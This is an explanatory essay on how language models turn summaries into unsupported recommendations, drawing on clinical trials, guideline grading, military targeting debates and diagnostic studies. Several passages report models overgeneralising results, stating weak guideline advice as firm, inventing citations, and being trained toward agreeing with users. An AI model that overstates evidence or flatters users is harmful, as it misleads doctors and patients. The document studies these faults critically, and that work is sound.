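# Unsupported recommendations from language models in medicine, the military and finance

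## What makes a recommendation unsupported

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Doctors, military staffs, bank employees and members of the public use these programs to summarize long material such as patient records, clinical trials, intelligence reports and rulebooks. Sometimes the reply goes beyond the request and recommends what someone should do. A recommendation is unsupported when the available evidence does not justify it, or justifies it less strongly than the wording implies, even if it turns out to be right.

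Decision support is software that gives information or advice to a person who then makes the decision. In a hospital, it may read a patient's record and suggest a test or a drug. In a military headquarters, it may draft courses of action, which are the plans a staff presents to a commander to choose from. In finance, it may advise a saver where to invest or flag a suspicious-looking payment to a compliance officer. The person has the final say in all of these settings, but this is a safeguard only if they check the advice. People tend to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it or despite contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

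### Summary, prediction and recommendation

A summary consists of descriptive statements, which report what is or was the case, such as what happened in a trial or what a record contains. A reader can check a summary against its source. If the two agree, the summary is faithful, even if the source is mistaken. A prediction concerns something not yet known, such as whether a patient will develop a blood clot, and later events show whether it was correct. A recommendation states what someone should do.

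A recommendation is still a recommendation when it is worded softly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that most of the ten models they tested drew broader conclusions than the texts they summarised, and some of their examples involve advice. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients with heart disease. In a model's summary, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". The abstract already leaned towards advice, but "should be considered" is a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee object to such shifts because the researchers may have deliberately avoided making a recommendation for lack of evidence.

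Recommendations are also harder to check than predictions. Eyke Hüllermeier (2021) points out in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* that tomorrow's weather will exist regardless of the forecast, and a disease exists regardless of the diagnosis, but no "ground truth" therapy exists for a prescription to match. To know which therapy was best, a doctor would have to know how the same patient would have fared under every alternative, but the doctor can observe only one of those outcomes. A decision also requires preferences about how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as probabilities, and data about outcomes do not contain those preferences.

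A recommendation needs more than a true finding to support it. The evidence has to be strong enough to justify the advice, and it has to come from people and circumstances similar to the case at hand. Someone also needs to have weighed the consequences of wrongly advising for or against an action.

### From a trial result to an instruction

After a hip or knee replacement, patients take a drug to prevent clots in the veins. The clots may form below or above the knee, or lodge in the lung, where they can kill. An Australian trial called CRISTAL compared aspirin, a cheap tablet, with enoxaparin, an injected form of heparin, in 31 hospitals. Each hospital gave its eligible patients one drug for a period and was then to switch to the other. The investigators stopped enrolment early because the gap between the groups had crossed a limit they had set, and only 16 hospitals had switched. *Venous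 Thromboembolism Prophylaxis in Major Orthopedic Surgeries and Factor XIa Inhibitors*, a review, reports that 3.45% of patients on aspirin and 1.82% of those on enoxaparin had clots with symptoms within 90 days, a difference of about 16 patients per thousand.

Peters and Chin-Yee use this trial as one of their examples. According to its abstract, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of symptomatic clots among patients having the operation for osteoarthritis. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that the study suggests "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. Nothing in that sentence is invented, and many surgeons would agree with it, but it turns a result for certain patients into a general claim about two drugs. It also omits the osteoarthritis and the 90-day limit. Peters and Chin-Yee call a present-tense claim like this,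 about a whole category and with no quantity attached, a generic.

The general claim needs its own evidence, and there is some. *Aspirin or enoxaparin for VTE prophylaxis* (2024) included everyone enrolled in CRISTAL, including patients with partial or repeat replacements and with other diagnoses, and found rates similar to those in the original analysis (3.27% on aspirin, 1.76% on enoxaparin), but more than nine in ten of those patients had osteoarthritis. A bigger difficulty is that "more effective" mainly describes below-knee clots, which accounted for most of the difference (2.4% on aspirin, 1.2% on enoxaparin). Above-knee clots occurred in 0.2% of each group. The dangerous clots are those above the knee or in the lung, and Nita Kulkarni, a hospital physician who appraised the trial, notes that it was too small to settle the question for either.

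The model stopped at "more effective". Going on to "use enoxaparin" would depend on several matters that the clot rates give no information about.

Any drug that prevents clots can cause bleeding. In the 2024 analysis, 0.29% of patients on aspirin and 0.52% of those on enoxaparin had a major bleed. With 20 cases in one group and 25 in the other, chance could explain the difference. The data are compatible with enoxaparin causing anywhere from about two fewer major bleeds per thousand patients than aspirin to about five more. Telling someone to use enoxaparin implies that this question is settled.

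Cost is another consideration. The magazine The Hospitalist puts aspirin at about $0.13 a dose and enoxaparin at roughly $9, and adds that some patients may refuse injections. In *Aspirin Versus LMWH for Thromboprophylaxis Following Hip or Knee Arthroplasty*, Javor, Belančić and colleagues (2025) counted the treatment of clots, bleeds and repeat operations as well as the price of the drugs. They estimated that enoxaparin would save a hospital doing 1,000 replacements a year between $17,075 and $56,450. They priced clots at the top of the published range and bleeds at the bottom, and both choices favour enoxaparin. Enoxaparin may well cost less overall, but only a separate analysis can show that, and its assumptions are open to dispute.

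Whether a recommendation is supported also depends on the patient. Javor and colleagues report that the Arthroplasty Society of Australia accepts aspirin for people at low or routine risk of clots but rejects it for people at high risk. An average over a whole trial is therefore not enough to choose a drug for both groups. The CRISTAL investigators gave neither aspirin nor enoxaparin to people who already took certain anticoagulants or had a bleeding disorder, so the trial provides no support for recommending enoxaparin to them.

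Finally, CRISTAL is not the only trial. Javor and colleagues found four others that compared aspirin directly with enoxaparin or a close relative of it. None showed a significant difference in clots, though the largest had 324 patients, too few to count for much. Two large trials followed in 2026, both with different comparators:

- Shivakumar, Matino and Zukor (2026), in *Rivaroxaban Then Aspirin vs. Aspirin Alone after Total Hip or Knee Arthroplasty*, compared aspirin alone with five days of rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant tablet, followed by aspirin. Clots occurred in 0.48% and 0.45% of patients. They did not count below-knee clots, the very kind that made the difference in CRISTAL.
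- Pellegrini, Lambourne and colleagues (2026), in *Prevention of Venous Thromboembolism after Total Hip or Knee Replacement*, randomised 18,883 patients to aspirin, warfarin or rivaroxaban, and could not show that aspirin prevented clots and deaths as well as the other two.

Neither trial tested enoxaparin, so neither overturns CRISTAL, but both provide evidence on whether aspirin alone is good enough. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, introduced the Shivakumar trial by saying that the preferred drug "remains uncertain".

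"Use enoxaparin" may still be good advice. Javor and colleagues favour enoxaparin and its relatives after reviewing the trials then available and adding up the costs, so readers can dispute their reasoning. The same advice drawn from one sentence of one abstract has no comparable reasoning behind it.

### Weighing the two errors

Pellegrini and colleagues' figures show why a recommendation needs more than evidence about outcomes. At face value, rivaroxaban led to about three fewer clots or deaths per thousand patients than aspirin (0.94% against 1.26%), but about six more cases of bleeding, wound reoperation or heart attack (3.48% against 2.91%). Which drug is better depends on how much worse one kind of harm is than the other.

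Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, has a simple rule for this. Call it a false alarm to act when action was not needed, and a miss to hold back when it was. Let p be the probability that action is needed. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and holding back has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper course when

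p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. Suppose a doctor puts the probability that a patient has a clot at 0.15 and must decide whether to start treatment before a scan is available. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, and the doctor should treat. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, and the doctor should wait. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm of treating is 0.85 in both cases. The expected harm of waiting is 1.35 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

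Two doctors can read the same record, accept the same probability and give opposite advice without either being wrong about any fact, because they can disagree about how bad one mistake would be compared with another. Advice based on the record alone still assumes some such comparison, which the record does not provide.

The formula assigns zero cost to a correct decision, so each cost in it must be the extra harm compared with deciding correctly. It also assumes that p is known. If the evidence is compatible with any probability from 0.05 to 0.25 and the threshold is 0.10, a little more information could reverse the advice. Hüllermeier distinguishes this kind of uncertainty ("I don't know") from ordinary chance ("I know it's a matter of chance"), and argues that a system should be able to represent both. A system that only advises does not have to name a single action. It can offer a set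 of acceptable options, rank the options, or abstain, which means declining to recommend because the evidence is insufficient. If the patient did need treatment, abstaining is an omission, a failure to recommend what should have been recommended, and the patient suffers the harm of missed treatment.

### GRADE: two ratings for every piece of advice

Panels that write clinical guidelines commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which gives each recommendation two separate ratings. Quality of evidence, rated from high to very low, is how much confidence the underlying findings deserve. Strength of recommendation, rated strong or weak (also called "conditional"), is how sure the panel is that following the advice will do more good than harm. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues,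 2026) explains that a panel deliberately makes a recommendation weak, because the evidence is limited or because patients differ in what they value, to leave the choice to the doctor and the patient.

The strength of a recommendation need not match the quality of its evidence. Maida and colleagues collected 59 recommendations from four European guidelines on the bowel. Their counts imply that ten were strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, while seven were weak ones based on high- or moderate-quality evidence. The decision threshold explains how either can be reasonable. Low-quality evidence may justify a strong recommendation when missing a problem would be disastrous and acting has few downsides. When benefit and harm nearly balance, the choice may remain open even if the evidence is excellent.

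A model can repeat a guideline's advice without conveying how strong each recommendation is. Maida and colleagues wrote a short case for each of the 59 recommendations, put it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and had three specialists judge the answers. The content agreed with the guideline in 91.5% of cases. The wording was appropriately firm for 38 of the 44 strong recommendations but only 5 of the 15 weak ones. The judges faulted wording such as a plain "should" for a weak recommendation. The proportions are rough, because there were few weak recommendations and the judges knew each rating beforehand, but the gap is wide. Maida and colleagues use the term "certainty inflation" for stating weak or conditional advice as though it were firm. Such advice is unsupported even when it recommends the action the panel chose, because the evidence does not justify the firm wording.

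### Unsupported, false and invented

Whether a recommendation is supported depends on the basis for it, not on whether it turns out to be right. The doctor who treats a patient with a 0.15 probability of a clot, when the threshold for treatment is 0.10, acts on supported advice, even though 85 out of 100 such patients will turn out not to have had a clot. A lucky guess is unsupported even when the patient does well.

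An unsupported recommendation is also different from a hallucination, which is content that a model has made up, such as a trial that never took place. Peters and Chin-Yee use the word more broadly, describing overgeneralisation as a subtle form of "hallucination", whereas Maida and colleagues treat certainty inflation as separate. The narrower use is more practical because the two faults need different checks. Anyone can expose an invented trial by looking for it, but looking for CRISTAL would only confirm that the trial exists and that the clot rates are correct.

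A citation can support a fact without supporting a recommendation based on it. Grounding means tying each statement to an identified source that supports it. Developers often attempt this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and the model answers from them. A link to CRISTAL grounds the statement that more patients had clots on aspirin than on enoxaparin. It does not ground the recommendation "use enoxaparin", which also needs sources on bleeding, cost and the patient's risk, and a judgement about how much worse a clot is than a bleed.

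## The case for requiring evidence or forbidding recommendations

Critics of unsupported recommendations have proposed two kinds of restriction. An evidence rule would let a model recommend only what it can show evidence for. A summary-only rule would let it find and summarise material but forbid it from recommending anything in some settings. Few people defend either rule in exactly that form. Doctors who demand evidence also tend to want people to make the final judgement, and campaigners against AI in targeting mostly want a temporary halt until governments agree on rules.

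### Recommending only with evidence

Evidence-based medicine, which dates from the 1990s, bases treatment on systematically appraised research and not on individual authority alone. *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the standards of evidence-based medicine to language models. It distinguishes data, information, evidence and practice, using diabetic eye disease as an example. Photographs of the retina are data, and the signs of disease that a grader finds in them are information. Trials and long-term studies provide evidence that early detection and treatment reduce the risk of losing sight. Advising adults with diabetes to have regular eye examinations is practice.

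Under this scheme, whatever a model writes is information. It becomes evidence only after people have checked whether the studies behind it are sound, agree with one another and apply to the patient. A model that finds ten good trials can still give a bad answer if it combines them badly.

One argument for an evidence rule is that nobody can check advice without knowing its basis. A doctor who reads "examine this patient every two years" can only trust the advice, ignore it or repeat the research. If the advice comes with the studies behind it, the doctor can see whether they included anyone like the patient. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asks developers of military software to show users how the inputs led to an output, how much weight each dataset had and how current the data were, so that users can challenge the output. It made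 this request in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*.

The sources a model cites may not be the real basis of its advice. Wu and colleagues note that models sometimes invent citations or misquote real ones. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In an evaluation that Wu and colleagues cite, retrieval systems gave actionable answers to 48% of clinical questions, compared with under 5% for general-purpose models.

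Another argument is that fluent wording hides weak evidence. According to Wu and colleagues, a model asked to judge the quality of a trial can write what reads like an expert appraisal without doing the reasoning. They cite studies in which models agreed with expert reviewers on 57–70% of judgements about bias in trials. One of those studies used Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues concede that their numbers may date quickly, but they think human appraisal would still be needed with better models. They write that the limit on what models should do also reflects "the governance functions required for evidentiary use in clinical medicine". This argument concerns who should be answerable for a judgement, so it would apply even if a model appraised trials better than the experts, though someone who cares only about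 how patients fare need not accept it.

People also overstate weak evidence. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the US Central Intelligence Agency's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, described the habit in lecture notes from the early 1970s, which his former colleague Jack Davis later published. Davis's *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* records that Kent took "probable" to mean odds of about three to one. Everyone understood this when an estimate came out, but over the following months readers came to treat the estimate as a plain yes and forgot the one chance in four that it was wrong. Kent also knew that a busy official might ignore a cautious warning, which tempted analysts to push their conclusions beyond the evidence. He said of doing so, "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." The case for an evidence rule therefore does not depend on models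 being worse than people. Kent's experience suggests that listing the evidence once is not enough, because the doubts can drop out as others repeat the advice.

A flaw in a model also reaches everyone who uses it. *Invisible prescribers* (van Kolfschooten and Gross) makes this point about the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. A search for medical advice used to return hospital sites, public agencies, newspapers and patient forums, which a reader could compare. Now many readers read only the AI answer. In November 2025 Google's answer to a question about cleaning teeth with coconut oil gave detailed instructions for "oil pulling", which dental science does not support.

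A second opinion is no safeguard against a model's error if both doctors rely on that model. Suppose one doctor in twenty would wrongly approve a certain remedy, and doctors make this mistake independently. A patient who asks two doctors has a 1 in 400 chance of hearing the wrong advice twice. If both doctors instead pass on the same model's answer, which has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, that chance rises to 1 in 20, the same as the chance of getting wrong advice from one doctor alone.

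Like a shared model, a clinical guideline reaches thousands of doctors at once, so a mistake in it spreads just as far. But a guideline panel publishes its evidence and ratings, so outside specialists can find and report mistakes. An evidence rule would apply the same requirement to models. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct it for everyone at once.

The last argument is that someone who requests a summary has agreed to be told what a document contains, but has not asked for advice. Van Kolfschooten and Gross add that most people who search Google for health information never chose to consult an AI. Taken strictly, this argument excludes even well-supported advice from a summary, which a rule requiring evidence would allow.

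A model that is forbidden to make recommendations can still point out dangers. Suppose one page of a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and another lists a new prescription for amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. Leaving this conflict out of a summary because nobody had asked for advice would be dangerous, but the model can report it without recommending anything. If it puts the two facts next to each other at the top of the summary, any doctor will know what to do. Cases in which the reader would not know what to do are harder.

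A model allowed to recommend only what trials have established would have the least to offer where research is thin. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous results may not exist for rare diseases or for patients with several illnesses at once, and that doctors then have to act on limited studies, experience and the patient's wishes. They propose that the model show where evidence is lacking. Guidelines support regular eye screening, for example, but there is much less evidence on how often to examine someone with early, stable disease who takes one of the newer drugs. A model could usefully report that gap and set out the related evidence, but the doctor would still have to choose an interval.

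### Keeping value judgements with people

Evidence about outcomes cannot by itself determine the threshold for acting, so supporters of a rule that limits models to summaries conclude that a person who can be held accountable should decide how to act on the facts. Wu and colleagues hold a version of this view, in which the model searches for, extracts and tabulates the evidence, and a doctor weighs it against the patient's values.

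The argument is strongest when the decision is whether to kill. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls this a qualitative judgement that depends on context, and warns against replacing it with a statistical output. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had, among other things, required systems to be explainable and traceable, and limited their speed and scale to what users can mentally handle. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) also call for a halt to using AI as a basis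 for target recommendations until international rules exist.

These demands could cover some summaries as well as recommendations. If an officer ordered a strike relying on a model's summary of intelligence, the summary would arguably be the basis for the decision, and the moratorium would cover it. Access Now, Amnesty International and many others go further in a joint statement. They want states to stop using AI tools, including language models, in targeting altogether, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

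The ICRC is more permissive. It insists that people determine whether an attack is lawful, but accepts that software may give them "analyses, recommendations and predictions". It would exclude such software from the command and control of nuclear weapons, and would forbid feeding its recommendations, without further human intervention, into weapons that target people. For other uses, it says an output must never be the sole basis for a legal assessment, which in practice is closer to an evidence rule than to a ban.

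One reply to the argument from values is that people can supply the values and leave the rest to the model. A patient might say that a clot would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary course of treatment, and the model could then apply the threshold formula. This could work in medicine when a patient has a settled view, but it is harder to do in war. The ICRC notes that some states already estimate civilian casualties by computer, and that commanders use the estimate as one source among several. The commander still judges whether the harm would be excessive. To automate that judgement, someone would have to decide how many civilian lives a given military advantage is worth, perhaps years before the attack and without knowing its circumstances.

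### Sherman Kent and his critics

Intelligence services worked out a similar division of labour long before language models existed. Kent gave it its best-known form in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Davis explains in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent thought intelligence officers should not set objectives, draft policy or make plans. They should keep policymakers well informed and point out "the stubborn fact they may be neglecting". If asked, officers could also "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". Kent's rule is therefore looser than a summary-only rule, because it lets analysts set out the options and their likely consequences as long as they don't pick one.

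Kent's main reason was that analysts who worked directly for policymakers would bend their findings to suit their bosses. He thought good management could fix the other drawbacks of closeness, such as trivial errands and sloppy research, but he saw no solution to this one. His reason applies only partly to language models. They have no careers to protect, but training on users' approval can teach them to agree with users. Davis mentions a benefit that applies more fully to language models. Officials who favour opposing policies can all draw on the same intelligence unit, and they would have less reason to trust it if it openly took a side.

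Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed the book that year, thought Kent had misunderstood the job. He complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they had only to read out. Kendall wanted them to show leaders what the United States could influence. He thought an analyst should identify the factors that would determine whether and when General de Gaulle took power in France, and explain how outsiders could affect them, rather than predict the date. Such statements are descriptive, but a reader can almost infer from them what to do.

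Later practice moved somewhat closer to Kendall's view. Robert Gates, who headed the CIA's analysts from 1982 to 1986, wanted every assessment to spell out its implications for American policy, and experienced analysts invoked Kent to resist him. Brown (2020) argues in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* that separating analysts from policymakers has made intelligence easy to ignore, and that analysts can advise closely without becoming partisan, much as doctors and lawyers do. fp21, a group that wants to reform American foreign policy-making, reports that decades of reviews have recommended closer collaboration.

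The worst failure of Kent's career cannot settle whether advisers should work closer to policymakers or further from them, because both sides can cite it. In September 1962 his office judged it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would place offensive missiles in Cuba, and photographs proved it wrong the next month. Brown argues that the analysts worked too far from policymakers to see how threatening American missiles in Turkey looked to Moscow. Kent drew the opposite lesson in his lectures, saying that analysts and policymakers had shared the same assumption about Soviet behaviour, so neither group challenged the other.

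Kent's rule left decisions to officials, but it did not stop intelligence from shaping them. The American Interest's *Action Memorandum* (2009) defends the principle that analysts determine "what things mean, not what to do about them", but admits that an assessment often drives the debate. In its example, analysts concluded in late 2002 that North Korea was gathering material for a secret uranium programme, and that conclusion pushed Washington towards confrontation.

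Davis thinks the two approaches can coexist. An analyst might spend a day or a year helping to draft policy, so long as nobody presents the result as an intelligence assessment. Similarly, a language model would make recommendations only on request, label them as recommendations, and keep them separate from the summary.

### Who answers for a machine's proposal

Critics of AI targeting also argue that it becomes unclear who is responsible when a machine proposes a target and a person approves it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries often use AI systems to "launder accountability". She says the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice because people under pressure tend to approve what the system suggests.

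An American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When The Independent and Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, asked about the strike, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

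Better records would fix part of this. A log could record what the system proposed, what it relied on and who approved it, and both Human Rights Watch and Guyot and Moyes ask for traceability. But reviewers could not tell from a log whether the approver had thought about the proposal. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated as a target by a system called Lavender. The ICRC suggests slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought, but armies would then lose some of the speed that attracts them to these systems.

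### What a ban would leave in place

A summary-only rule would still leave a risk, because an error in a summary or translation can lead towards an attack just as a recommendation can. Khlaaf gives an example, which she attributes to an Associated Press investigation. The Israeli military used language models to translate intercepted Arabic, and a model translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake.

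Every summary leaves things out, and the omissions can steer a reader as a recommendation would. Van Kolfschooten and Gross asked Microsoft's Copilot what a heart attack feels like in women. It listed some symptoms but left out cold sweats, sudden shortness of breath and anxiety resembling a panic attack. A woman with the omitted symptoms might reasonably decide not to call an ambulance, even though nobody had advised her against it.

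Supporters can accept this and still defend the rule. A reader who doubts a summary can compare it with the source and find what is missing or mistranslated, but there is no such document for checking a choice between two harms. This defence works for a doctor who has the patient's record to hand, but it is much weaker for an officer who cannot read Arabic or a member of the public who does not know which symptoms to look for.

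A ban could also prevent benefits. The ICRC thinks that careful use of AI might help armed forces notice civilians, recognise protective emblems and choose weapons that do less incidental harm. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have already suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. That pattern is good evidence of what armies will do without new rules, but weaker evidence of what would happen under the restrictions the ICRC proposes.

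In medicine, a ban on recommendations might lead patients to seek advice elsewhere. A patient whose hospital's software gives no recommendation can type the same question into a search engine, where, as van Kolfschooten and Gross point out, AI answers appear by default and users cannot permanently turn them off. How many patients would do this is an empirical question, but if enough did, a strict rule for hospitals could leave people with worse advice than a looser one. Van Kolfschooten and Gross want regulators to address this by treating AI search answers as health communication and holding them to standards of accuracy, transparency and accountability.

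## The case for judging recommendations by results or leaving them to professionals

Under either an evidence rule or a summary-only rule, some good advice will go unsaid. People who favor more permissive approaches consider that loss the greater danger. Some would judge a recommendation by what happens to the people who follow it, whether or not it includes a citation. Others would let a model suggest freely because a qualified person decides what to do. Elizabeth Nolan Brown expresses the impatience behind both views in Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026). She does not expect machines to take over healthcare soon, but thinks they could do more to help doctors "if we let them".

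### Judging advice by its results

Judging by results works for a system's advice as a whole but not for a single recommendation, because nobody can see how the same patient would have fared without it. Researchers can only compare a group treated with the model's advice to a group treated without it. Suppose 10 in every thousand patients come to harm at a clinic whose software cites a study for each suggestion, and 7 in every thousand at a similar clinic whose software cites nothing. A patient would have good reason to choose the second clinic.

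Supporters of an evidence rule can reply that the comparison between the clinics is itself fairly good evidence. The two sides would still disagree about whether evidence for a whole system is enough or each recommendation needs its own. An average can hide a group of patients for whom the advice is regularly bad, and a doctor who isn't given reasons for the advice will find it hard to spot them.

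### The thin evidence behind human advice

Human experts would often fail a strict evidence rule too. European cardiology guidelines grade their evidence A, B or C, as defined in *A Guideline for Guidelines*. Level A means several randomised trials, or analyses that pool several studies. Level B means one randomised trial or large studies without randomisation. Level C covers expert opinion, small studies, registries and studies of past records.

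Level A evidence can be very rare. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* counted the recommendations on CT scans of the heart in the guidelines available in 2024. Only 2 of 40 European recommendations and 2 of 54 American ones had level A evidence. The panels still put 18 recommendations from each set in their strongest class in favour, so at least 16 of the 18 in each set lacked level A evidence.

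*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review that covers more than heart scans, found a similar mismatch in 76 guidelines published from 2013 to 2024. About 49% of the recommendations were strong, while 46% had only level C evidence. The review equates level C with expert opinion alone, which overstates the problem if level C also includes small studies. It also scored the panels' rigour, which was weakest in searching systematically for evidence, setting criteria in advance for selecting it, and external review. These practices make a guideline easier to check than a model's answer, so weakness in them makes guideline panels a less reliable standard than supporters of an evidence rule might hope.

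A model that could recommend only what several randomised trials support would have to drop 90 of those 94 recommendations on heart scans. Doctors would lose its help where research gives them the least guidance. This is a serious objection to the strictest evidence rule, but it doesn't apply to a milder rule modelled on GRADE, which would allow weakly supported advice as long as the model labelled the support as weak. However, models can be poor at this labelling, as Maida and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

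Thin evidence behind a guideline does not justify thin evidence behind a model's own suggestions. A level C recommendation may still reflect the judgement of specialists who have treated hundreds of such patients and have put their names to it. That judgement still supports the recommendation when a model repeats it, but it does not support a recommendation the model makes up.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

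Microsoft has some of the most striking evidence that models can outperform doctors. In its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a language model plays a panel of clinical experts who work through a case together. According to KSL's Reuters report, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if needed, revising its working diagnosis throughout. Older evaluations of medical AI typically supplied all the facts at once, often with multiple-choice answers.

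EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results that Microsoft's researchers published in Science on October 22, 2026. On 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

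The size of the system's advantage depends on the doctors' working conditions. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, reported Microsoft's earlier claim that the system was four times as accurate as doctors. In the 2026 figures, it is nearly four times as accurate as doctors working without references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who may look things up. Doctors in practice can also ask a specialist, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The journal's cases were unusual and confusing, and few general physicians would expect to solve them alone. The emergency cases are therefore a better guide to ordinary work, and the system's lead there is still large.

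These scores measure diagnosis, which an examiner can mark as right or wrong. They do not show whether the system would choose the right treatment.

The benchmark does include one kind of recommendation, because each test the system orders is a proposal to do something to a patient. Microsoft estimated the cost of the tests, so a system that ordered everything would look expensive. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems, according to EconoTimes. This is good evidence that the accuracy did not come from indiscriminate testing. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the benchmark measures the cost of a needless biopsy but not the injury it can cause a real patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will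 compare its assessments with those of physicians.

Another study in Science, from April 2026, came closer to treatment. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same Boston hospital tested an OpenAI model, partly on the records of real emergency patients (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). In one case, the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the patient's symptoms. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at both diagnosis and decisions about managing care. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so nobody's health depended on the model's answers. Most of the field has this limitation, because researchers usually evaluate language models retrospectively (Sautmann and Schwartz, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, 2026).

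### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model that advises clinicians during patient visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Penda system that was close to a strict evidence rule. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind staff what to do for some common conditions. The trees and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered few of the problems patients brought in, and clinicians still made many errors in diagnosis and treatment.

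Penda then built AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but need not obey. The model's instructions include a summary of relevant clinical guidelines, so its advice has some evidence behind it, but it can also comment on cases that no decision tree covers.

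For the 2025 study, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it, a useful improvement, though errors remained very common.

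OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the notes. The raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Their agreement about treatment was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, so it is less of a concern than the fact that the raters saw only notes. A clinician whom the software prompts to write fuller notes will look better to the raters even if the patient receives the same care, and the largest improvement (32%) was in taking histories.

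Patients' own reports were less clear. When Penda called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and about six in ten patients did not respond.

A later trial made patients' health its main measure. *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Researchers randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD, a medical education site, reports that it failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans,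 and antibiotic costs were lower. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* concludes that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

The trial so far gives no support to the results-based view, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the tool cut treatment failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.74%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. The total of about 86,000 is nearly nine times this trial's enrolment, and the true requirement is higher because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another.

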